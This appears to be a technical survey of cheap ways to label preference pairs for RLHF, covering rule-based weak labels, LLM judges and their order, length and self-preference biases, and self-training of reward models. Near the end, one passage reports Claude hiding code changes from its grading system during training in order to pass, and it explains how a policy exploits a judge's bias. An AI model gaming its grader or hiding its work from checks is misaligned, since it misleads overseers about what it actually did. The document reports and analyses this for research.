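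Snorkel can search for correlated pairs of rules and include the strongest links in its model. Searching 100 rules and 10,000 items took 15 seconds, compared with about 45 minutes to fit every possible link. The developer still has to choose how strong a link must be to be included, because including too few leaves some double counting and including too many makes the model start to fit noise.

Something similar probably happened with preference data. If all nine HH-RLHF rules voted the same way, their measured accuracies would justify 85% confidence. Without the rarely triggered keyword lists, agreement among the other six would justify 68%. Yet Hauptvogel and colleagues report 15,810 pairs on which the label model's confidence was at least 98.5%. The most likely cause is that the model treated correlated rules as independent and accurate. Its confidence scores can still be used to rank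 pairs by clarity, but not as the probability that a label is right.

Weighting the rules' votes does not always help much. Ratner and colleagues compared it with a plain majority vote on five tasks and found gains between 0.1 and 7.0 percentage points. The gain is largest when a moderate number of rules vote on each item, because a few rules seldom conflict and the majority of a very large number is usually right. Their tasks were also better suited to rules than preference labeling is. A typical rule checked whether the word "causes" appears between a chemical and a disease, and Snorkel's default settings assume that rules are between 62% and 82% accurate.

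In the preference datasets, combining the rules in a label model added little accuracy over the length rule alone, which had the highest coverage. If random guesses fill in where the length rule abstains, it is right on 52.1% of labelled HH-RLHF pairs, compared with 53.2% for the label model. On the recalculated UltraFeedback, the length rule does slightly better than the label model, at 66.6% compared with 66.0%.

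### What the weak labels did for reward models

Hauptvogel and colleagues trained reward models from DeBERTa V3, a small language model, with and without the weak labels. They report F1, which balances two kinds of classification error and is close to accuracy when both classes are equally common. The label model had matched 52.97% of the removed labels in HH-RLHF, 56.56% in the original UltraFeedback and 64.45% in the recalculated version.

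The fourth dataset, MT-Bench, holds human judgements, mostly by graduate students. It was too small to split in the same way, so the researchers generated about 24,000 new pairs with two 7-billion-parameter models and labelled them with rules fitted to MT-Bench. These pairs have no clean labels, so the accuracy of the weak labels is unknown.

| Dataset | Original labels | F1, original labels only | Best F1 with weak labels (number added) | F1 with all weak labels added |
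|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.14 | 54.06 (1,051) | 51.74 |
| HH-RLHF | 2,895 | 53.78 | 54.69 (2,432) | 52.15 |
| HH-RLHF | 7,236 | 56.14 | 56.01 (988) | 51.61 |
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.50 | 57.65 (956) | 52.09 |
| UltraFeedback | 968 | 58.12 | 60.77 (2,106) | 58.81 |
| UltraFeedback | 2,419 | 61.34 | 63.42 (1,890) | 58.63 |
| UltraFeedback | 4,838 | 64.30 | 64.73 (476) | 58.30 |
| UltraFeedback, recalculated | 1,146 | 65.11 | 68.28 (453) | 64.54 |
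| UltraFeedback, recalculated | 2,863 | 69.00 | 70.99 (323) | 65.28 |
| UltraFeedback, recalculated | 5,726 | 71.60 | 73.51 (692) | 65.61 |
| MT-Bench | 898 | 71.23 | 78.24 (16,522) | 75.97 |

On HH-RLHF, weak labels never helped a model that already had 7,236 or more original labels. The gains with fewer original labels were below one point and may be due to chance. With 1,448 original labels, five of the nine mixtures beat the starting score and four fell below it.

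F1 rose more on UltraFeedback, mostly with small batches of high-confidence weak labels. A model with 968 original labels improved with every batch, though adding all 47,405 weak labels raised F1 by only 0.7 points. Adding 1,890 weak labels to 2,419 original ones raised F1 from 61.34 to 63.42, but adding 21,242 lowered it to 59.28. If the rules' errors were random, adding all 51,531 weak labels to the recalculated version should have raised the signal-to-noise ratio by about 14%, by the arithmetic above, but F1 dropped by six points. The reward model evidently learned a pattern in the rules' errors.

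Each original label still improved F1 more than each weak label did. On the original UltraFeedback, increasing the number of original labels from 968 to 2,419 raised F1 by 3.2 points, while adding 2,106 weak labels to the 968 raised it by at most 2.7. The 2.7 figure is slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best batch by its score on the test pairs. The UltraFeedback labels also come from GPT-4, so a rule that matches them may not match people's judgments.

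The largest gain was seven points, on MT-Bench with a very large batch. Every mixture beat the starting score, but scores rose and fell from one batch size to the next, and the test set had only 386 pairs. No experiment used clean labels on every pair, so the share of the gap recovered can't be calculated. Hauptvogel and colleagues also didn't train a policy with any of these reward models.

The researchers' list of mistakes shows what the rules miss. In the Nebraska pair, "What year?" is the longer response and "1867" contains a number, but neither fact shows which one answers the question. The researchers suggest a rule that looks facts up in a database or asks a language model, but such a rule would no longer be cheap. The rules failed in a different way on a question about reaching the dark web. One answer was longer, harder to read and less varied, and it matched several favourable patterns,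 so the label model picked it with high confidence, but the human labeller preferred the short, direct answer.

### Ranking the criteria, or the models

Two other designs from 2023 also replace the labeller with a fixed rule but need no label model. In HERON, the method from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023), a person only ranks the criteria by importance. HERON compares two responses on the most important criterion. If they differ by more than a margin, set at one standard deviation, that criterion decides the label. Otherwise HERON moves to the next criterion, and it discards the pair if none separates the responses. Several minor criteria can never outvote a major one, as they can in a weighted vote, so correlated minor criteria do less harm.

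For language models, they used HelpSteer ratings and ranked correctness first, then helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A policy trained on the resulting pairs with DPO won 64.57% of comparisons against the model it started from, averaged over four automatic judges. Policies trained on weighted sums of the same ratings won 56% to 57%, but they used a different training algorithm, so the ranking may not explain the whole difference. The ratings came from human annotators, so this test avoided tuning weights but still needed human labelling. The method becomes cheap when the criteria can be computed automatically, as in the team's programming experiments, which used the share of tests passed, the type of error, and similarity to an expert's program.

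Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, label each pair by which model setup wrote each response, without reading the responses. They assume that a larger model, given more and better example conversations in its prompt, writes the better response. They ranked five setups of LLaMA, from 30 billion parameters down to 7 billion, had each setup answer the same 10,000 prompts, and labeled the response from the higher-ranked setup as preferred. After filtering, about 13,700 pairs remained.

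The reward model trained on the synthetic labels agreed with human choices on 65.2% of pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, against 71.8% for one trained on 43,835 human labels. The researchers describe this as 90% of the upper bound. But always choosing the longer response gives 59.4%, and the model trained on synthetic labels closes only 47% of the gap between that rule and the model trained on human labels. The length rule scored much lower in the first table, at 52.36%, which suggests that a rule should depend on the kind of prompt. HH-RLHF also contains harmlessness pairs, where a short refusal may be the better answer.

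Much of the labels' accuracy came from filtering. One filter removed responses with evasive openings and most pairs in which the supposedly better response was short. Without it, accuracy fell to 55.5%. The other kept only pairs on which a reward model trained on ratings from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange agreed. That reward model scored 63.7% by itself, so the new labels improved on an existing source by 1.5 points. The ranking could also fail. Kim and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model with carefully written examples won more comparisons than the 30-billion-parameter model with ordinary ones. The final policy beat two open models of the time, Alpaca and Dolly-v2, in 55.0% and 58.5% of human comparisons, but the team did not train the same policy on human preference labels.

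### Letting a language model write the rules

Writing good rules takes skill and time, and since 2025 language models have done much of this work. The generated programs in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) resemble the hand-written ones, with readability formulas, regular expressions that detect lists, and a check for hate speech. *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) describes the current version of the system, PAJAMA. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 scoring programs for each dataset from ten sets of criteria. Using 500 labelled pairs, the researchers set the minimum score difference at which each program votes, dropped programs below 50% accuracy, and kept fewer than twenty. A Snorkel label model combined their votes.

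Across five preference datasets, the programs matched 78.11% of the reference labels, about as many as a 13-billion-parameter language-model judge, while GPT-5 with extended reasoning matched 85.72%. The programs scored far higher than the hand-written rules, though the two were tested on different datasets. Sending the pairs on which the programs were unsure to a model judge raised accuracy further.

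The researchers also used the programs to relabel 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets and trained reward models on the new labels. For the Prometheus dataset, writing the programs cost $7.21, compared with an estimated $363.97 for GPT-4 labels. The reward model trained on the programs' labels scored 92.20% on Prometheus test pairs, five points below the one trained on GPT-4's labels. On RewardBench, the model trained on the programs' labels did better, scoring 55.83% against 52.23%, but neither score is far above guessing. Cheaper judges than GPT-4 are now available. At the rates Banerjee and colleagues paid for an open-weight judge, labeling 20,000 pairs with one vote each would cost roughly $6 to $12.

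The stronger argument for programs is that a developer can read and repair them. Huang and colleagues added decorative formatting or unsupported citations to responses of equal quality and counted how often the preference changed. Formatting changed which response the programs preferred on 23.13% of pairs, a higher rate than for any of the nine language models compared. After a coding agent removed the bonuses for bullets and numbered lists, the rate fell to 13.74%. The repair was incomplete, because the decorated response now won 53.28% of the time, up from 48.92%.

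*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) reports programs that agree with human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 does on whether a document is relevant to a search, and that cost less than $0.50 per search topic. The paper suggests future work on resistance to keyword stuffing. Vulnerability to keyword stuffing would matter more in RLHF, where the policy could learn to exploit it.

### The same statistics with stronger sources

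A label model works the same way whether its votes come from a word count or a large neural network. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to 33 reward models and model judges. Its system, Weaver, selects answers rather than labeling preference pairs. Llama 3.3 70B writes 100 answers to a question, each of the 33 sources scores every answer, and Weaver returns the answer most likely to be correct.

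Reward models give scores on different scales, so Weaver first rescales the scores and turns each into a vote of correct or incorrect. It uses correct answers for about 1% of the questions, or roughly five to ten, to set the cut-offs and estimate how often Llama is right. Next, it discards sources that vote the same way nearly every time, unless almost all answers really are right or wrong. It then uses the agreement among the remaining sources to estimate how often each one accepts a correct answer and how often it rejects a wrong one. Under the independence assumption, Weaver can calculate the probability that an answer is correct from these estimates.

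Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time, averaged over four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Accuracy was 68.4% when taking Llama's first answer, 72.2% when taking the most common answer, and 69.1% when using a plain average of ten leading reward models. A perfect selector would have reached 91.9%. The plain average does badly because the sources differ so much in quality, with about 29 points between the best and the worst. In a separate comparison, discarding uninformative sources raised accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%.

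Much of this design would be simpler for preference pairs. A reward model's label is whichever response it scores higher, so the developer doesn't need to set cut-offs or put scores on a common scale. Shuffling the responses puts the correct one in each position half the time, so the developer doesn't need labels to estimate that rate either. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list labels for RLHF in mathematics and reasoning as future work. The transfer looks promising there because a response is still right or wrong.

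Inferring accuracy from agreement is harder for open-ended preferences. Many reward models score long answers higher, and the method would count this shared bias as accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues saw smaller gains from each added source, which they attribute partly to correlated biases on hard questions. The method also assumes that each pair has one true label. If users split 60:40, it would treat a source that matches the minority's preferences as inaccurate and give it less weight.

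## Using a language model as the judge

The rules in the previous section mislabel pairs like "1867" and "What year?" because none of them uses the question. A language model can take the question and both responses as input and choose the better response. Labels made this way are called AI feedback, and training on them is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

### From a prompt to a soft label

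Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, set out the labelling procedure step by step:

1. Write the criteria. The prompt opens with instructions, which can simply ask for the better response or can be as detailed as a human rater's guidelines. A few solved examples may follow.
2. Add the user's prompt and the two responses, numbered 1 and 2.
3. End with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=" and read off the probabilities that the model's next word is "1" or "2". Rescale the two so that they sum to one.
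4. Swap the responses and repeat.
5. Average the two results for each response and keep the average as the label.

Suppose the judge compares two summaries, A and B. With A first, it gives "1" a probability of 0.80, so A's probability is 0.80. With B first, it gives "1" a probability of 0.65, so A's probability is 0.35. Averaging the two orders gives A 0.575, but a developer who asked only in the second order would have recorded B as the winner.

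Converting the judge's two answers to log-odds separates the effect of content from the effect of order. The log-odds in favour of A are 1.39 and −0.62. Half their sum, 0.38, is the judge's preference for A, and half their difference, 1.00, is its preference for whichever response comes first. If the order effect is the same size both ways, the average of the two probabilities is always above 0.5 for the response that the judge prefers on content, but it understates how strong that preference is. For example, with a content preference of 1 and an order effect of 4 in log-odds, the average is 0.52, while content alone would give 0.73.

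The average is a soft label, meaning that it records a probability instead of a winner. If d is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss on this pair becomes

loss = − [0.575 · log σ(d) + 0.425 · log σ(−d)]

This is lowest at d = log(0.575/0.425), or 0.30. With a hard label, the loss has no such lowest point.

### The first large comparison with human labels

Lee and colleagues used this procedure to relabel pairs that people had already labelled. They used the large version of Google's PaLM 2 as the judge and the smallest version for the reward models and policies. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, writing helpful replies and writing harmless replies, with Anthropic's data used for the two reply tasks. People then judged the trained policies against a baseline that had no preference training.

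| Task | AI labels that match human labels (best prompt) | Reward model accuracy, human / AI labels | Policy result, human / AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 79.3% / 74.2% | Beats baseline 73% / 71% of the time |
| Helpful replies | 69.1% | 76.0% / 67.8% | Beats baseline 64% / 63% of the time |
| Harmless replies | 72.1% | 72.1% / 69.7% | 76% / 88% of replies harmless (baseline 64%) |

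In direct comparisons, people chose the policy trained on AI labels over the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. The reward models trained on AI labels were clearly less accurate at predicting human choices, so a developer who measured only that accuracy would have expected a worse policy.

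Labels from a much weaker judge, the smallest PaLM 2, worked nearly as well. They agreed with people on summaries only 62.7% of the time, but the resulting policy still beat the baseline 68% of the time. This fits the controlled tests described earlier, in which noise rates below 30% or 40% did limited harm.

Some of the improvement over the baseline came from writing longer summaries. Both trained policies wrote summaries more than a fifth longer than the baseline's, and after a statistical correction for length their win rates fell to 61% for human labels and 59% for AI labels. The 78% agreement on summaries is also inflated, because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human labeller was confident, yet they compare it with agreement of 73% to 77% between people.

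Adding AI labels to the human ones brought no further gain. Lee and colleagues also tried skipping the reward model. The judge rated each new response from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those produced by training a reward model on the same small judge's labels, or 56% after the length correction. This design also keeps the reward from going out of date as the policy changes, but it requires calling the judge throughout training.

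### What stronger judges changed

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026. On MT-Bench, excluding pairs that people had called ties, the judges matched between 78.8% and 85.1% of human choices. GPT-4o, from May 2024, matched 83.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, matched 84.8%. On JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, GPT-4o scored 66.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6%.

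In under two years, judges became far better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones but hardly better at matching human preferences. People disagree with each other, which probably limits how closely a judge can match them. Judges also rank differently on different tests. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A developer therefore needs to test a judge on the kind of pair it will label.

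Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement makes judges look too good, and recommend Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their best judge on MT-Bench had 84.9% agreement with people but a kappa of only 0.51. Correcting for chance agreement explains only part of this gap. If both figures described the same pairs, chance agreement would have to be 69%, but two raters who each choose either side half the time agree by chance on 50%. The kappa evidently includes ties, which the agreement rate leaves out, so much of the gap comes from judges and people disagreeing about which pairs are ties.

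### One verdict or a checklist

A developer can ask the judge for one overall verdict or have it score each response against a written checklist, called a rubric. HealthBench, a test of medical chat, has 48,562 checklist items for 5,000 conversations. Each item has a weight, and some items subtract points for faults. To turn such scores into a preference label, the developer picks the response with the higher total. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for advising an ambulance and 4 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and subtracts 6 for giving a drug dose without asking about allergies. A response that advises an ambulance and asks about the pain gets 14 points, so the developer picks it over one that advises an ambulance but gives a dose without asking about allergies, which gets 4.

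The judge sees one response at a time, so there is no order effect. The checklist also lets experts write the criteria and leave the scoring to a model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes reinforcement learning with expert-written checklists on models from 4 to 235 billion parameters. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models score every item, and a smaller judge is trained on the median scores.

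A judge can still score a checklist wrongly. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave twelve judges items that a program can check, such as an instruction to use no commas. The judges were right on 81% to 91% of them, so it is better to check items of this kind with code.

Asking the judge to reason before it answers helps a little. On the three tasks Lee and colleagues tested, reasoning raised the judge's agreement with people by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points with a plain prompt, and by 0 to 0.6 points with detailed instructions. Adding solved examples to the prompt was riskier, and eight of them lowered agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%.

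### When another judge adds little

Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If the second repeats every mistake of the first, they are still right only 80% of the time when they agree, so paying for the second judge does not make the labels more accurate.

Real judges share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is approximately

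effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Having the judges reason first raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

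The same nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes on preference pairs from RewardBench. Their majority vote was right on 92.7% of pairs, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%. Choosing models from different companies did not prevent correlation, since the most correlated pair of judges on the sentence task was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to four to six independent votes, but that estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, which hides any individual's bias.

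*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) describes how to decide whether to pay for another judge. The developer runs all candidate judges once on a small labelled set and predicts the correct label from the pattern of their answers. A new judge is worth adding if it reduces the squared error of that prediction on held-out pairs by more than a set threshold. A judge that adds nothing to the current panel counts as a copy, even if it is accurate. A judge that helps only on a certain kind of pair counts as a specialist, and the developer calls it only for those pairs.

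| Test | Best single judge | All seven judges | Selected judges (average calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena100K, human preferences in open-ended chat | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% (1.0) |
| RewardBench | 96.8% | 96.2% | 96.6% (1.8) |
| LLMBar, ordinary and deliberately misleading pairs | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% (3.5) |

On human chat preferences, the method stopped after one judge. The gain on LLMBar came partly from sending its subsets to different judges. The test's subset names made this possible, but a developer labelling new pairs would first have to identify the misleading ones.

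Zhu and colleagues then added four exact copies of one judge. Their method ignored the copies, but a jury that weights judges by estimated reliability double-counted them, as happens with correlated rules, and its squared error on LLMBar rose from 0.206 to 0.286. A full panel can still be worth using. On RewardBench, a model trained to combine all seven outputs had a squared error of 0.020, compared with 0.029 for the selected judges.

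### Order

Order bias remains common among language model judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed 24% to 53% of the verdicts from four judges that had to pick a winner. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory verdicts on 78.7% of pairs in one set of long responses.

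The size of the position bias depends on the task as well as the model. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5's choices on MT-Bench were only 4 points from an even split between positions. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs where the order changed the same model's verdict, and in 794 of them the model chose whichever response came second.

Repeating a question with the responses in the same order does not reveal a judge's order bias. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly identical answers on repeated runs but favoured one position by 19 and 12.5 points respectively. Judges can show order bias even when they can tell the responses apart. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Many chose correctly in only one order, but in those cases the more capable models' explanations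 identified the flaw more than 86% of the time.

Showing each pair once in random order turns the position bias into random noise, so the exchange rate for random errors applies. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results doubles the number of calls but removes most of that noise. A stricter option is to keep only pairs that get the same verdict in both orders, which discards many close pairs. Some bias may remain with any of these methods. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tested corrections on a related task, sorting items into ordered categories, and none eliminated the effect.

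### Length and familiar style

Swapping the order of the responses doesn't correct for length bias, because the longer response is longer in both positions. Norman and colleagues report almost no length bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is surprisingly low, because Hauptvogel and colleagues found that people chose longer responses on average in MT-Bench, and a judge that matches most of their choices should show some link with length. The result also comes from a single prompt, so it isn't safe to assume that length no longer matters.

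Lee and colleagues corrected for length after training. They fitted a curve that predicts which response wins from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for responses of equal length. They note that this works only if the curve models the relationship correctly, and suggest penalising length differences during training as a more principled fix.

Judges also tend to favour their own responses, though researchers disagree about why. Pombal and colleagues turned programming tests into checklist items and counted how often judges passed code that had failed. GPT-5 did so 20 times as often for its own code as for code from unrelated models. A ratio that large is possible only if the rate for unrelated models was low, at most 5%. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and it was especially common on items about communication or emergency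 referrals.

A language model may approve its own faulty code simply because it cannot detect the mistake it made when writing it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes measuring self-preference as how much more often a judge favours its own poor answers than equally poor answers from a model of similar ability.

Two experiments that hid authorship got different results on self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, so style could not affect the scores. Self-preference disappeared, although labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score whoever had made it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used written medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed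 only about 8% of the effect. Both results make sense if judges respond to familiar features of the text. If so, hiding names helps little in preference labelling, because the judge must still read the text.

Self-preference matters even when the policy writes both responses, because the judge can still favour the one more like its own output, and training then makes the policy write more like the judge. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Self-preference was also much weaker with checklist scoring than with direct comparison of two responses.

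### How a small bias reaches the policy

High average agreement can hide a bias that training will amplify. Suppose people care only about quality, and the quality difference between two responses follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The judge adds 0.3 to the score of any response that sounds confident, and in half of the pairs, only one response sounds confident. On those pairs, the bonus reverses the label only if the confident response is worse by less than 0.3, which happens 12% of the time. The judge therefore agrees with people on 94% of all pairs.

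A reward model trained on these labels also learns the bonus for sounding confident. Improving quality is difficult, but the policy can sound confident on every prompt and gain the 0.3 bonus each time. A new agreement test on the trained policy's responses might then show even higher agreement than the first, because both responses in each pair sound confident and the bonus cancels.

Policies do exploit such weaknesses in automated scoring. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its models, that during some training exercises Claude hid code changes from the system grading its work in order to pass.

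### What developers disclose

Human preference labels are still used for frontier models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. After pretraining, the company trained the models towards the values in a written constitution. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 included synthetic data from other models and may have included user feedback. Another Claude model grades Sonnet 5.5's answers for political even-handedness. These descriptions do not give the share of preference labels that comes from people.

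In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model to judge answers about images without using human preference labels. They used pairs of responses where they already knew which was better, for example because they had inserted errors into the other one. They kept only verdicts that were correct whichever response came first. The judge's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 38% to 54%, level with a model eight times its size. On safety questions in a second benchmark, its accuracy rose only from 32% to 33%, while GPT-4o scored 67%. Training on inserted errors about objects and numbers evidently taught the judge little about which answers are safe.

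### Whether judges can replace people

The case for replacing ordinary annotators with language model judges is strong. Current judges agree with about 80% to 85% of clear human choices on MT-Bench, while the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The datasets differ, but the judges appear to be in the same range as the labellers. The best judges also make few mistakes on questions with a correct answer. In tests by Lee and colleagues, policies trained on AI labels did as well as those trained on human labels.

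Lee and colleagues themselves write that human experts, trained to assign preferences carefully under strict policies, should remain the standard in medicine, law and employment. On HealthBench, self-preference was worse on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy, which is a reason for caution. Kohli found that models share errors, so a second or third model is a poor substitute for an expert's check, and developers may want to send some doubtful pairs to a person.

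For judgements about values, the annotators' role matters more than the model's accuracy. A reliable model can take over most of what Coyne calls the extension role, in which annotators apply the designers' criteria. Where annotators act as an authority, replacing them with a model removes their say, even if the model predicts their answers perfectly.

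## Letting a model trained on a few labels label the rest

A developer who already has some trusted labels can train a model on them and use it to label the remaining pairs. The alternative, a general-purpose judge, applies preferences it learned in someone else's training. Researchers call the trained model's predictions pseudo-labels. In self-training, the model trains on its own pseudo-labels, usually over several rounds.

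### The self-training loop

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, use a language model that takes a prompt with both responses and gives the probability that each one is better. The procedure is short:

1. Train the model on the labelled pairs.
2. Run it on every unlabelled pair, and record which response it favours and with what probability.
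3. Keep the pairs on which that probability is at least 0.8.
4. Go back to the original model and train it on the labelled pairs plus the kept ones.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new model.

Without the threshold in step 3, the model learns nothing new from the loop. Suppose it gives response A a probability p of being preferred. If p becomes the label, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference d is σ(d) − p, which is zero because p = σ(d). If the label is simply "A", the response the model already favors, training pushes the scores further apart in the same direction. The model becomes more certain but ranks these pairs as before.

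The threshold helps because confident predictions are usually more accurate than the rest, and patterns in the pairs the model labels confidently can also apply to harder ones. For example, a model trained on a small labelled set might learn to prefer an answer to a counter-question, so it confidently labels "1867" as better than "What year?". Across thousands of pairs labelled this way, the preferred answers may also tend to be specific. The retrained model can then use specificity to choose between two answers that the first model could not separate.

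Confident mistakes spread in the same way. Suppose people prefer a detailed answer to a brief one 60% of the time, but the labelled set has only ten such pairs and the detailed answer won nine. Nine or more wins would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so a model that learns many patterns will probably learn some that are skewed like this. The model now predicts a 90% preference for detail, which is above the threshold, so it marks the detailed answer as the winner in all 90 unlabelled pairs of this kind. In the next training set the detailed answer wins 99 times out of 100, and the prediction rises to 99%. The unlabelled pairs can't correct the error because the model supplies their labels. This confirmation bias is a risk for any method that trains a model on its own predictions, including *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025), which gives pseudo-labels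 to single responses.

Some later methods add safeguards. *PerSPL* (2026), which trains reward models for individual users, starts each round from a randomly reset model and recalibrates its confidence on labelled pairs only. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains several reward models for control tasks and keeps a pseudo-label only when confidence is high and the models' predictions vary little. These safeguards would not catch the mistake in the example, because the labelled pairs show a 90% preference for detail and several models trained on them would probably make similar predictions.

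### Gains on RewardBench

He et al. pooled eight public datasets with about 700,000 pairs, hid most of the labels, and ran three rounds. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Model | Labels used | Those labels only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All labels | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43,750 | 68.83 | 78.98 | 82.78 | 84.19 | 86.21 | 88% |
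| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.44 | 55.34 | 62.24 | 62.54 | 65.76 | 76% |

Only about 8% of the unlabelled pairs passed Llama's threshold in the first round, but 47% did by the third. The extra computation was modest, since Llama trained on about 780,000 pairs across all rounds, compared with 700,000 in the single fully supervised run, which took 128 GPU-hours. The gains shrank towards the end, and in later work self-training without new human labels stalled.

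The 88% depends heavily on the starting point. With 175,000 labels and no self-training, Llama scored 83.72. The researchers judged that this left too little room for improvement, so they started from 43,750 labels. For a team with 43,750 labels, self-training was worth slightly more than 131,000 extra labels, which would cost $13,000 to $66,000 at the vendor prices quoted earlier for general comparisons. A team that already had 175,000 labels could gain at most 2.5 points by matching full supervision.

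Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy in some categories falls. PairRM is a 0.4-billion-parameter model built to compare responses, so He and colleagues gave it no new labels, only unlabelled pairs from another dataset. Its average accuracy rose from 58.03 to 70.12. The whole gain came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 39.80 to 88.91, while the changes in the other three categories roughly cancelled out. On Chat Hard, which covers difficult chat comparisons, accuracy fell from 53.29 to 42.98, which is worse than guessing.

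He and colleagues attribute the drop to response length, because the ordinary chat category favours longer responses and Chat Hard favours simpler ones. Self-training may not be the main cause, since Gemma scored about 36 on Chat Hard both before and after it, and only 37.50 when trained on every label. PairRM had no fully supervised run to compare with. Llama, the largest of the three models, improved from 40.79 to 59.21, although it lost almost five points in the last round while its average was still rising.

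The "fully supervised" labels are not all human, since the mixture includes UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels and SHP's Reddit scores. The Llama result therefore measures how well self-training can reproduce this mixture's labels, and is weaker evidence about whether self-training can replace human judgement.

The researchers also ran a small test in which Gemma-2B reward models from before and after self-training labeled the same pairs, and a pretrained Gemma-2B was trained on each set of labels with DPO. On MT-Bench's ten-point scale, GPT-4 scored the policy trained on the earlier labels 1.76 and the one trained on the later labels 2.29, compared with 1.41 for the model without preference training. All three scores are poor, and the test included no policy trained on the original labels, so it doesn't show how much was left to gain.

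### A small labeller for larger policies

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used a much smaller labeller and a simpler procedure. They trained OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on part of HH-RLHF with DPO. This model then labelled all the other pairs by picking the response with the higher DPO reward. There was no threshold and there were no further rounds. They trained policies with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on these labels and, for comparison, on the human labels for the same pairs.

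The main measure was the average score that a separate reward model gave each policy's responses. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy scored 4.84 with OPT-125M's labels and 4.63 with human labels. Mistral-7B, a larger policy, scored 7.90 with OPT-125M's labels and 7.19 with human labels. Yet OPT-125M's labels matched the human ones on only 60.6% of pairs.

Noise in the human labels explains part of this. If the 63% agreement rate of Anthropic's crowd workers is due only to random errors, each worker was right on about 75% of pairs. A labeller with independent errors would then need to be right on only 71% of pairs to match the workers' labels 60.6% of the time. That estimate is probably too high for OPT-125M, which learned from human labels and may have copied some of their systematic errors.

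A control experiment suggests that many of the mismatches were harmless. When Tao and Li flipped human labels at random until they matched the originals on 60.6% of pairs, as OPT-125M's labels did, the policy scored only 3.91. OPT-125M disagreed with people mostly on close pairs, and the separate reward model scored OPT-125M's choice higher in 44.3% of those disagreements. Gao and colleagues had found that errors on close pairs were about as harmful as random ones at the same noise rate, but every error in their test was wrong by definition, while some of OPT-125M's mismatches may correct the human labels.

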